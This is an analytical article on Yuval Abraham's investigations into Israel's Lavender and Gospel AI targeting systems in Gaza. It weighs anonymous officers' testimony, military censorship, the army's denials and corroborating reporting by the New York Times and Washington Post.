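# Yuval Abraham's reporting on Israel's Lavender and Gospel AI targeting systems

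## Yuval Abraham, his publishers and the rules for choosing military targets

Yuval Abraham is an Israeli investigative journalist who reports on the software that the Israel Defense Forces (the IDF, or "the army") uses to find bombing targets in Gaza. Two of his investigations made that software widely known. The first, on the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), a program that recommends buildings and other structures as targets, came out on 30 November 2023, according to the authorised translation on the German-language site Emanzipation (2023). *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published on 3 April 2024, describes a second program, which scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants.

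Both reports rely mainly on anonymous intelligence officers, and the central dispute is over how much humans checked before the army bombed a target. One officer said that checking a person marked by Lavender took about 20 seconds. The army rejects this account. In a public statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) maintains that a trained analyst always identifies the target and that a commander then decides whether to strike.

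### How Abraham works

Abraham writes for +972 Magazine, a nonprofit that Palestinian and Israeli journalists run together, and for Local Call, its Hebrew-language sister site. Both outlets are small. +972 had six full-time staff when the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) profiled them in *+972 and Local Call*, and Abraham worked between the two newsrooms. He also co-directed *No Other Land*, which won an Oscar for best documentary. The Guardian, a British newspaper, has joined the two outlets in publishing some of the testimonies he gathered from soldiers. It also co-produced *NAZA*, the 2026 film that he and Rachel Szor made from interviews with 24 soldiers (Abraham and Szor 2026, *‘NAZA’*).

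Abraham told a festival audience in Perugia that Israeli outlets that criticise the army tend to look at what individual soldiers did, while he and his colleagues look at "the protocol itself", meaning the rules that senior officers hand down. One officer can testify to a single bombing, but a claim about standing policy needs several officers from different posts, or a document. His publishers don't pretend to be neutral. +972's editor, Ghousoon Bisharat, speaks of its "clear and uncompromising political principles", and Abraham and Szor conclude that the mass killing of civilians in Gaza was intentional. A reader can doubt that conclusion and still take seriously what an officer reports having done at a desk.

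Abraham said in *Mass Assassination Factory*, a December 2023 Democracy Now! interview, that he spoke to seven current and former intelligence officers for the Gospel report. All seven had taken part in bombing campaigns in Gaza, though not all in the current war. The six officers who were sources for the Lavender report had all served in the current war and worked directly with AI to produce targets.

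Abraham finds sources by phoning them, and they talk for different reasons. Some joined up or returned to intelligence work after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, soon felt that they were taking part in atrocities, and want Israelis to know. Others see nothing wrong with what they did. Their accounts are in some ways more useful, because an officer who defends a practice has little reason to invent it as an accusation. One of the Lavender sources confirmed that the checks were minimal and defended this, arguing that a junior militant isn't worth an analyst's time.

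The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a near-complete reprint of the article in a public catalogue of AI-related harm, illustrates how Abraham cross-checks. He often counts how many sources agree. Four sources told him that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. When one source said officers could kill up to 20 civilians alongside each junior militant and another said up to 15, he printed both figures. The figure of 20 seconds for checking a target comes from one senior officer, B., who was describing his own routine, although other sources described the same kind of check.

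Where he can, Abraham compares the testimony with evidence from outside the intelligence units. B. said officers knew that a strike in Shuja'iya, east of Gaza City, on 2 December 2023 would kill more than 100 civilians. Abraham also cited the army's statement that it was aiming at the Hamas commander Wisam Farhat, the account of a resident who found 11 relatives dead under the rubble, and a finding by the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem that the bombing destroyed dozens of buildings and killed dozens of people. These sources confirm the strike, its target and its rough scale, but they can't confirm B.'s claim about what officers knew beforehand.

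He also asks the army for comment, and the Lavender article prints the army's denials next to the claims they answer. The film *NAZA* has drawn more criticism for how it handles the army's response. An opinion piece on the Israeli news site Walla, *יש עדויות, אין תחקיר* ("There is testimony, there is no investigation"), called the soldiers' accounts disturbing but faulted the film for leaving out basic details and not engaging with the army's version.

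"My knowledge is partial," Abraham said in the 2023 interview. His sources on the bombing of high-rises, for instance, had done that work before the current war, so he inferred his account of the October 2023 strikes from army statements and from what had happened to particular towers.

Abraham's articles and the army's reply are public. So is *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book in which an officer writing as "Brigadier General Y.S." argued for a machine that would produce targets in bulk. Five sources in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, told Abraham that their commander wrote it. *NAZA* is free to watch online from 7 December 2026, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *גם בישראל* (2026). On the film's website, *נז״א*, Abraham and Szor list the Local Call investigations behind the film, along with reports by the New York Times, the Washington Post and others that readers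 can check it against.

Readers have to rely on Abraham's judgement about who the witnesses are, because they can't learn their names, ranks or postings. They also can't see the full interviews or inspect the internal test of Lavender's accuracy that several witnesses mention. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* describes how the film hides the witnesses' faces in darkness and digitally alters their voices. Abraham and Szor say the soldiers feared retaliation by the state. That fear looks reasonable. The Israeli outlet Arutz 7 reported in *נתניהו דורש* ("Netanyahu demands", 2026) that in October 2026 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked the army chief, the head of the Shin Bet security service and the attorney general to investigate and prosecute the film's participants.

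### The military censor

The officers' accounts also had to pass the military censor, because Israeli law requires journalists to submit any article on security for review before publication, as the Committee to Protect Journalists explains in *Under the radar Israel steps up censorship and suppression of independent reporting* (2025). Abraham said in the same 2023 interview that the military had to vet everything he had published, and that there were things he could not say. A wartime order that The Intercept (2023) obtained listed eight forbidden subjects, including the weapons that the IDF uses.

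Israel's military censor barred 613 articles outright and cut parts of another 2,703 in 2023, the year of the Gospel report, according to Index on Censorship's *Israeli military censor bans highest number of articles in over a decade* (2024). In 2024, the year of the Lavender report, it barred 1,635 articles and partly censored 6,265, the highest totals in +972 Magazine's *Breaking new records, Israel sees unprecedented spike in media censorship*, whose data begin in 2011. The totals fell to 753 and 4,974 in 2025, still about double the earlier yearly average, according to News Times' *Israel’s censor silenced 5,700 reports in 2025* (2026). All these counts come from +972, which has an obvious interest in the subject, but it got the 2025 figures through a freedom of information request.

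The censor doesn't acknowledge its cuts, as the Columbia Journalism Review points out, so outsiders can't tell what, if anything, it removed from Abraham's reports. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, thinks more is lost because reporters never start stories they expect the censor to ban. Rapoport's example is a January 2024 report on bombs that release lethal gas into Gaza's tunnels. The censor objected to the first version and allowed a much fuller one only after it emerged that the gas had also killed Israeli hostages.

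The military censor's clearance of the Lavender story doesn't mean the army accepted its claims. The censor reviews copy for harm to security, and the army's spokesperson denied much of the article.

### Approving a killing, before and after October 2023

Abraham's sources describe the older procedure as deliberately slow. The army used the term "human target" for a senior militant whom the air force was allowed to kill in his home even with civilians around him. The sources called this method especially brutal because it often killed the target's family too, and said that in earlier wars the army used it only against senior commanders in order to respect the law.

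Each name went through what the army calls incrimination, which means establishing that a person is a militant whom it may attack. An officer first cross-checked the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then found out where he lived and how to trace his communications. Finally, the officer confirmed in real time that the man was at home. The list had a few dozen names, so analysts could do all of this by hand.

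An official who had served in earlier operations gave Abraham a similar account for the Gospel report. "We did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members for bombing," the official said, in a passage that *Mass assassination factory*, an article on an activist website, quotes at length. A house where the army expected five civilian deaths "would not always be approved", which implies that commanders sometimes did approve such a house. Two of the Lavender sources remembered a stricter rule, under which the army accepted no civilian deaths when it killed low-ranking militants. The accounts are compatible if the official had higher-ranking targets in mind, but they are a reason not to assume that the older wars were free of this kind of killing.

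On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. The sources said the army responded by making every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, regardless of rank or importance. The list grew from dozens of names to tens of thousands.

The army could not incriminate that many men by hand, and Israeli intelligence had not even been following most of them. "We didn't know who the junior operatives were," B. told Abraham. So the army used automated software for much of the work of identifying and locating them. Some of the tools already existed. Abraham dates the push to automate to 2019, when Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, set up a Targets Division of hundreds of soldiers to produce targets faster. The change in October 2023 was a human decision about whom to kill, which led to the heavy reliance on software.

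It is less clear how long the wider policy lasted. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. Others said Lavender's list was still growing some weeks into the war. The sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped marking junior militants in bulk as targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure.

Dropping the limit on rank was not obviously illegal in itself. The army's published definition of a lawful target covers anyone it identifies as a member of an organised armed group and does not mention rank. Even A., an officer who harshly criticised the civilian deaths, called killing any Hamas soldier "clearly permitted and legitimate in terms of international law". The more serious legal questions are whether the man really was a Hamas soldier and who else was in the house.

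### The legal terms

Three rules from the laws of war govern those questions. *Distinction* is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. Under this rule, the army may bomb a Hamas rocket crew, but not a firefighter who is paid by the Hamas-run government.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the civilian harm that the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who expects to kill twenty neighbours along with one rifleman must call off the strike if the advantage of killing the rifleman doesn't justify those deaths. The test depends on what the commander expected, not on what happened, so the army's estimates matter. Five sources told Abraham that its target files record how many civilians a strike will probably kill. Such a figure is evidence that somebody estimated the harm, but it doesn't show whether anybody weighed that harm against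 the military advantage.

*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take, where feasible, to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. One such step is checking that the wanted man is in the building before bombing it.

The army and its critics agree on these rules but disagree about what officers did in practice. The IDF writes that its procedures require a proportionality assessment for each strike, as well as feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools in use in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that Israeli forces risk breaking the rules on distinction and precautions by using them.

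A *decision-support system* is software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. For example, a program puts a name at the top of a list, and an officer accepts or rejects it. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks a target without a person approving that particular strike. An example is a drone that circles over an area, detects a radar signal and dives on its source.

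Lavender and the Gospel are decision-support systems. None of Abraham's sources described either program as firing weapons; B. said the air force came at five in the morning and bombed the houses that officers had marked. Andersin (2025), a legal researcher at Leiden University, also analyses such tools as decision-support systems. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, experts attributed the carnage to concerted human decisions and rejected the view of some early commentators abroad, who had wrongly imagined weapons beyond their operators' control.

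Still, the category only establishes who formally decides, not how carefully they review the evidence. An analyst who works through the whole intelligence file counts as deciding, and so does an officer who listens to a recording just long enough to hear that the voice is a man's.

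## What Israeli officers told him about the Gospel and Lavender

The seven sources for the Gospel report described a bombing policy in which the software was only one part. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* uses their accounts to sort the army's targets in Gaza into four categories. "Tactical targets" are ordinary military ones, such as rocket launchers, weapons stores and armed cells. "Underground targets" are mainly tunnels, and bombing one can bring down the houses above it. "Power targets" are high-rises and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices. "Family homes" are houses that the army bombs to kill one resident it suspects of being a militant.

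The army's spokesperson said 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days, about half, were power targets. Three officers who had planned or carried out such strikes in earlier wars said the strikes were meant to hurt Palestinian society so that civilians would put pressure on Hamas. One said they had to look for towers "with half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas" and called that floor an excuse for destruction. Another said the army never hits a high-rise without something in it that it can define as a military target. By both accounts, the file always includes a link to Hamas, so a reviewer who checked only for such a link would approve the target.

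In those earlier wars the planners assumed that nobody would die. A source who knew the tactic well said the army took two to three hours to empty a tower, phoning residents, firing warning missiles and checking drone footage to confirm that people were leaving. Abraham found at least two residential high-rises that Israel brought down without warning in October 2023. Residents of one, the 12-storey Al-Taj building, said the collapse buried about 120 people. Abraham assumed these were power targets, but no officer confirmed it.

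### Speed and checks in the Gospel report

Abraham gives the Gospel as a likely reason the army kept finding targets to bomb in 2023. Sources who had served in the 2014 and 2021 wars said that at 100 to 200 targets a day, the air force ran out of militarily valuable ones within three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 the army counted 15,000 targets in 35 days and still had more. Abraham's sources said the Gospel processed more data than "tens of thousands of intelligence officers" could, and that it automatically recommended bombing the homes of suspected militants. Many of these men were fairly junior, because senior commanders go into the tunnels when a war starts.

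A former intelligence officer, who supplied the phrase "mass assassination factory", said somebody looks at every target before a strike but doesn't have to spend long on it. Another source, who had worked in the Targets Division, described following a checklist with no time to examine any one target in depth, and said the staff believed their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Neither gave a figure for the time spent per target or for the Gospel's error rate.

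The five sources who said that target files state the expected civilian deaths also said that a general order sets the maximum allowed. One of them said that under "Collateral Damage 5", officers could act on every file that listed five civilian deaths or fewer. Raising the maximum therefore permits strikes on a whole group of houses at once, without anyone reopening the files.

Another source told Abraham, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." But officers interviewed for the Lavender report said that in the current war, the army estimated those numbers by formula. The accounts may differ partly because some of the seven sources for the Gospel report knew only the earlier wars, when analysts spent far longer checking each house.

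### How Lavender scored people

Abraham's report on the Gospel said that the program found the homes of junior militants. In his Lavender article, six officers described Lavender as a separate program that marked the men themselves. Abraham does not make clear how the two lists were related.

According to the officers, Lavender learned to identify militants from information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It picked out characteristics these men shared, then searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A person with several incriminating characteristics got a high rating, and anyone above the threshold automatically became a potential target.

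The best-known examples of features, changing phones every few months and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, come from the 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, not from the officers. The book describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The officers' accounts suggest that communication patterns were at least one of Lavender's real inputs.

One source, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, objected that the team applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, in its training examples. The source worried that if the program learned to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as typical of a militant, it would also give high ratings to other civilians who used their phones in the same way. Only this source described the training data, but B., the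 senior officer, said that Lavender sometimes produced the names of civil defence staff and police.

B. said the number of names on Lavender's list "changed all the time" because it depended on where the army set the threshold for being a Hamas operative. Four sources gave a figure of 37,000, which B. described as the system's peak. That was the length of the list at one threshold, so it can't be used as a count of Hamas fighters or of people the army attacked. The army denies that any such kill list exists. On days without enough highly rated targets, B. said, officers attacked at a lower threshold because their superiors kept demanding more and "really shouted at us."

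In *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a later +972 Magazine podcast interview, Abraham called the threshold arbitrary and the program a black box, meaning that officers could not know how it produced the ratings they used.

### The sample and the 20-second check

At the start of the war, the army used Lavender as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks in, according to the sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists automatically. From that point, the sources said, officers were in effect to treat its selections as orders, and they didn't have to check why it had selected someone or look at the raw intelligence. Abraham doesn't say how many of the six sources described the sample.

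A score of 90% also depends on what the checkers counted as a link to Hamas. One source called this "a vague boundary" and asked whether it included a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or one who has left the organisation. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the team that trained the program, they would have marked some civil defence workers as correct identifications.

The only identity check left was for the officer to confirm that the target was a man. The military wings of both groups have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. checked by listening to the person's voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. "I had zero added value as a human," he said, apart from being a stamp of approval. He said officers had checked more carefully at first but stopped once they saw that the machine was usually right.

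The 20 seconds covered only this step. B. said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage. The army says an analyst independently examines every target.

Checking for a male voice could not show whether a man was a civilian, and it was a poor guide to age. One source said Lavender had marked some minors, because being over 17 "was not a condition".

The officers said Lavender mistakenly flagged police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because they communicated in similar ways to militants. It also flagged people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a device that had once belonged to one. B. said the most common error occurred when a wanted man gave his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army bombed that person at home with his family. "This happened often," B. said. Another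 source said people in Gaza constantly change phones in wartime, lose them, or pass them to a friend or a wife. The voice check could detect that a phone had passed to a woman, but not that it had passed to another man.

B. gave much of the most damaging testimony but also defended the system. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and said that everyone in his workplace, himself included, had lost people on 7 October. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." The officer who thought junior militants weren't worth an analyst's time said openly that not spending that time meant risking civilian deaths and attacks on the wrong person, and living with it. Neither man denied that the system made mistakes, but both thought the mistakes were acceptable in a war on this scale. A third source called the junior militants "garbage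 targets" but still found bombing them more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises for deterrence.

### Where's Daddy? and the choice of bomb

To bomb the people on its target lists, the army also needed their locations. The sources said its surveillance systems could easily link each person in Gaza to a family house. Tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", followed thousands of people at once. When one of them came home, the programs alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. One source called this "broad hunting" because officers copied names from the target lists into the tracking system and waited to see whom they could kill.

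All six agreed to some degree with the army's complaint that Hamas operates among civilians, and mentioned tunnels under hospitals and schools and militants travelling in ambulances. But several stressed that these house strikes were different because no military activity was taking place in the homes. The army struck the men there because they were easier to find. A., an officer in a target operation room, said the army bombed militants at home "without hesitation, as a first option".

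Fairly low-ranking officers could decide whom to track. One source said he had added about 1,200 names in a single day, entirely on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. He told Abraham, "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made."

The officers' dates are harder to reconcile. Sources said that in the first two weeks the tracking programs held several thousand names: members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank fighters, and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One source said that the list did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, after Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. But E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended at about the time the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists. In the podcast, Abraham said that for many months the only human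 check on a target's identity was confirming that the target was a man. The officers may have worked in different operation rooms under different instructions, but their testimony doesn't establish how long Lavender's lists led directly to air strikes.

Three sources said that the army used only unguided "dumb" bombs to kill junior men marked by Lavender. "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people," said C., who had used several of the automated programs. These bombs usually collapsed the whole house on the people inside. One source explained that a junior militant who lived in a high-rise might survive, because killing him there would take a costly "floor bomb", a more precise weapon with less effect on the rest of the building. In a building of only a few storeys, the army could kill him and everyone else inside. C. said nobody minded if a strike fell through, because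 "you have another 36,000 waiting."

### How many civilians the army would accept

Abraham's sources gave two limits on how many civilians the army could kill in a strike on a junior militant, 15 and 20, which may have applied in different weeks. In the Lavender article, B. recalled that the limit was 15 in the first week, fell to five, and then rose again. He said it was very hard to attack when the limit was five, "because if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it". A. said that officers could accept 20 deaths without special permission for most of his service. According to the sources, the army applied the same limit to all suspected junior militants, and nobody weighed the value of killing a particular man against the harm to the people around him.

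B. also said that in the first week officers "didn't really count people", since they couldn't tell who was at home. If so, the limit of 15 can't have restrained them much.

The limit rose with the rank of the targeted commander. D., another intelligence source, said there was a calculation for a brigade commander, another for a battalion commander, "and so on". The article's largest figure is for the strike on Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. One source said the army authorised the killing of about 300 civilians to kill him in the Bureij refugee camp on 17 October 2023, although it had only an imprecise idea of where he was. A resident recalled about 50 bodies and around 200 wounded on the first of five days of digging. This account supports the scale of the strike, but not the number of deaths the army had approved. In the podcast, Abraham said he wants at least three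 sources for a claim about a particular strike and mentioned Nofal's case as an example, but the article attributes the figure of 300 to only one source.

E. remembered somewhat lower figures, in the "high double digits, if not low triple-digits", and said the rules were very lenient. Even those figures are far above the limits that Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air war against the Islamic State group, described in 2021. Gersten had needed special permission for a strike that might kill 15 civilians, and the limit was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander.

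A limit works only if the estimate officers compare with it is accurate. The sources said that software estimated how many people had lived in a house before the war, using the building's size and a list of residents, then reduced that number by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house of ten counted as five people, though the results weren't always whole numbers. To save time, the army no longer watched the house to see who was there.

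This method undercounts when the people who stay behind crowd together. Suppose the ten residents never left and took in two displaced families of six. The house would hold 22 people, the program would still count five, and an officer with a limit of five could approve the strike. One source said the model "was not connected to reality" and described a real case in which the army bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

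Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family home that went ahead without the target inside because nobody had checked his location again in real time. One said this had happened to him many times. Another described a man whom the army had located at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were in the building. The source said that incident was part of why he agreed to talk.

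After earlier assassinations, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls to learn who had died. The sources said the army dropped this step for junior militants marked by AI, so they didn't know how many civilians each of these strikes killed, or even whether the target was dead. None of the six sources could say how many of the 37,000 people on the list the army later killed. B. spoke of "thousands", and another source said they had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes.

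### What *NAZA* adds

Abraham and Szor recorded the interviews with the 24 soldiers in *NAZA* over three years and published some of the testimony in articles almost immediately. They haven't said which soldiers spoke for which report, so the seven sources for the Gospel report, the six for the Lavender report and the 24 in the film can't be added together. When someone in the film repeats a claim from the Lavender article, it may be the same officer who made it there.

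Most of the 24 were intelligence officers who worked at screens. Screen Daily's reviewer describes interviewees who supplied intelligence or technical expertise to the people ordering the strikes. At least one also cleared strikes himself. He told Abraham and Szor that in hundreds of cases he had done so knowing in real time that a family was going about its normal life, with a man talking to his wife, a television on or a baby crying. When asked why, he answered, "You understand that the objective is to destroy."

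The Lavender officers described guessing who was at home. In this officer's account, the surveillance worked and he knew that a family was in the house, so better information about civilians would not have prevented those strikes.

The film-makers also emphasize where people were targeted more than who was targeted. They describe a system that "by design" goes after people in civilian spaces, according to Internazionale's *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (2026). Abraham and Szor conclude from the many cases in which the target wasn't there that the killing itself was the point. The absences alone don't establish this, since the Lavender officers attributed them to the hours that passed between an alert and a bomb. The testimony of the officer who listened to the families is stronger evidence for their conclusion.

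In September 2026, ynet reported that a clip from the film also alleges that commanders approved strikes they expected to kill hundreds of people. According to ynet, the army replied that it had never approved a strike liable to kill 500 civilians and that AI had never selected targets independently. This reply did not rule out the figure of about 300 deaths in the Nofal case.

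## The army's denials, its own documents and the outside evidence

The army does not deny that Lavender exists or that officers use it. Four days after Abraham's article, its spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the program as a way to collect and analyse information on alleged Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024). The army disputes Abraham's account of what the program does and how much officers rely on it. It set out its position in a reply to the Guardian in April 2024 and in a longer statement on its data tools that June. It last updated that statement on 19 October 2026, about five weeks after *NAZA* premiered.

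### What the army denies

The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" that cross-references intelligence on members of armed groups. It also said Lavender is not "a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Both sides could be right on this second point, because Abraham's sources never claimed that anyone had confirmed the 37,000 names. They said officers attacked people on the list without confirming them.

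The army was less ambiguous in another sentence of its reply, writing that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or one that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. The officers had described such a system, which rated people from 1 to 100.

The IDF's June statement gives more detail on how analysts are supposed to use the software. According to the statement, the Gospel combines separate datasets and suggests buildings or other objects that may be worth researching. An analyst must then independently examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. Lavender connects data points about suspected militants. Neither tool may be the sole basis for a target, "regardless of how accurate they are". It says these requirements come from a standing procedure that binds every intelligence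 officer. An operational commander, not an analyst, decides whether to strike.

The army says its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike and forbid strikes "on a category basis". The officers remembered a single limit on civilian harm for all suspected junior militants. Both accounts could be true if officers recorded an estimate for each house and then approved every strike under the limit, though that would be a minimal individual assessment.

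In its reply to the Guardian, the army also defends unguided bombs as standard weaponry, which pilots drop at a release point that the aircraft calculates. It says the clear majority of the munitions used were guided, and rejects "outright" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Nearly all of this describes rules. Neither document mentions the 20-second check, the sample of several hundred names or the limits of 15 and 20 civilians. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) opens with a sentence missing from the army's own page. In that sentence, the army calls some claims "baseless in fact" and blames others on "a flawed understanding" of its directives and the law, but it does not specify which.

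### What the army had already made public

The army had publicized the Gospel before Abraham wrote about it. Aviv Kochavi, who had just retired as chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. While still in the post, he had made the more modest claim that the Targets Center produced a year's worth of targets in a month or two, as Lappin reported in *IDF Now Identifies "as Many Targets in a Month"*. If a year's worth was 50, that is fewer than two a day. Kochavi may have been talking about different fronts, but it is safer to treat both figures as publicity than as measurements.

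Reports also differ on what the army meant by the figure of 12,000 targets it released in early November 2023. The Washington Post's December 2024 investigation took the press release to mean that the Gospel had helped the army bomb 12,000 targets. But at the time, Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* and a Guardian article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that military intelligence had *identified* that many. None of these reports establishes how many of the targets came from the Gospel.

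The army said that the Gospel's goal was a complete match between the program's recommendation and the analyst's, according to *Israel’s Targeting AI*, an article from RUSI, a British defence think tank. This supports the claim that an analyst makes a separate judgement. It also means that the army counted agreement as success, which gives an analyst little encouragement to disagree.

*The Human-Machine Team*, the 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, is more directly relevant to Lavender. The Washington Post names the author as Yossi Sariel and reports that he wrote it during a sabbatical at the National Defense University in Washington. Sariel wanted armies to build target banks with the names, locations and behaviour patterns of thousands of suspects. He expected that within five years such technology would replace 80% of the intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages.

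In the passage that Abraham quotes in his Lavender article, Sariel complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. So the head of the unit wanted approvals to go faster. But a book of proposals can't show what the army later built or how officers used it in October 2023.

In a February 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, "Colonel Yoav", who ran Unit 8200's artificial intelligence centre, came much closer to describing a real system. He said one of the centre's most significant tools "knows how to locate dangerous people" when officers give it a list of people they have already incriminated. The tool did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks, according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*.

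The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* also includes Yoav's explanation of the method. His team started with known groups, worked out each member's close circle and calculated relevant features. It would then "rank results and determine thresholds", and use feedback from intelligence officers to improve the algorithm. Abraham's sources described the same steps a year later, with known militants as examples, features, a rating and a cut-off.

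Ynetnews gave a slightly different account of the lecture, in which the system picked out the leaders of rocket units from a pool of known militants. That is a narrower task than finding unknown militants, but the step about close circles suggests that the tool could do both.

Yoav's account is very hard to reconcile with the army's claim in April 2024 that it used no system to identify militants. He said his unit was "operating today" a tool that identified them. The army could reply that he never named Lavender, or that it had stopped using the tool by 2024, but it hasn't explained the discrepancy in either of its two documents.

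The lecture does not support Abraham's claims about careless checking. Yoav said the tools helped produce 200 new targets in the 11-day war of 2021, so analysts would have had fewer than 20 a day to review. Like the army now, he and Sariel insisted that humans make the decisions.

### What other reporters found

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. Three of those interviewed said Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. A person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. Abraham had taken similar examples from Sariel's book, so the Post's interviews are separate testimony that Lavender used such information in practice.

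The Post's sources also said the army relaxed its checks. Officers had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction, but the army reduced that to one at the start of the war, according to two people. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times officers only had to confirm that the target was male. This person thought halving the work was "okay, because it's war", and objected only that officers "sometimes cut all the work".

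But the Post also reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Even three minutes is nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds, so B.'s routine can't have been universal.

The army relies heavily on the commander's decision as a safeguard, but one of the Post's findings weakens it. Former senior officials said intelligence reports to the leadership did not indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. "Everything was treated as the same," one said. A commander who doesn't know that a name came from a program has no particular reason to ask how anyone checked it. The army told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate.

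The New York Times investigation of the same month used a broader range of sources. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley and his colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. They also reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers who knew their content.

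They found that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the high command issued an order letting mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. A day later, another order capped the number of civilians put at risk by all strikes at 500 a day, but the army dropped that cap after two days. On 5 November, the army began requiring special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to its troops.

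This evidence is firmer than recollection, and it supports A.'s memory of a limit of 20. It doesn't fit B.'s memory of a limit of 15 in the first week and five after that, though B. may have been describing his own unit. E. recalled the strikes on junior militants stopping after a week or two, but the November order makes it unlikely that they stopped everywhere. The army acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said they remained lawful.

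Sixteen soldiers and officials described the databases, including Lavender, to Kingsley and his colleagues as lists of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, which is close to the army's description. But three officers said that some units treated anyone in Lavender as a confirmed militant. The army denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. In other units, officers confirmed that a man was a militant only if they overheard him talking about his part in Hamas's military wing.

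That variation between units could explain much of the disagreement between Abraham's sources and the army. Nobody outside the army knows how many units skipped the check, or for how long.

The reporting on civilian estimates is more consistent. Seventeen soldiers and officials described to the Times the kind of formula Abraham's sources described. It used phone activity to estimate how many residents remained in each of 620 sectors of Gaza. The Post's soldier described a version with traffic-light signals, which his unit used in a campaign against about 50 buildings. A building turned green when estimated occupancy was 25% or less, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb it. The model missed people whose phones had flat batteries and children without phones.

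Human Rights Watch found operational data on evacuations and expected civilian harm that the army had put online, apparently by mistake. The evidence for this kind of monitoring therefore includes the army's own data as well as accounts from anonymous soldiers.

Kingsley and his colleagues used a strike on a house in Gaza City to show what could happen when the model was wrong. Sixteen members of the Malaka family lived in the three-storey house before the war. On 16 November 2023 it held 52 people, according to two brothers who survived. Most of the neighbourhood had left, so the model would have suggested only a handful of civilians. Phone reception had also failed across Gaza several hours before the strike. The army, which said it was aiming at a tunnel, hit the house and killed at least 42 people. From November 2023, American special operations officers repeatedly warned the Israelis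 that the model was unreliable. The army's statement to the Times did not address the model.

C. attributed the use of unguided bombs to cost, but two officers told the Times that the air force was running low on guidance kits by November. A shortage could well have led to the preference C. described.

Some soldiers may have talked to more than one newspaper, so adding the witnesses together could count the same person twice, a problem the dated orders don't have.

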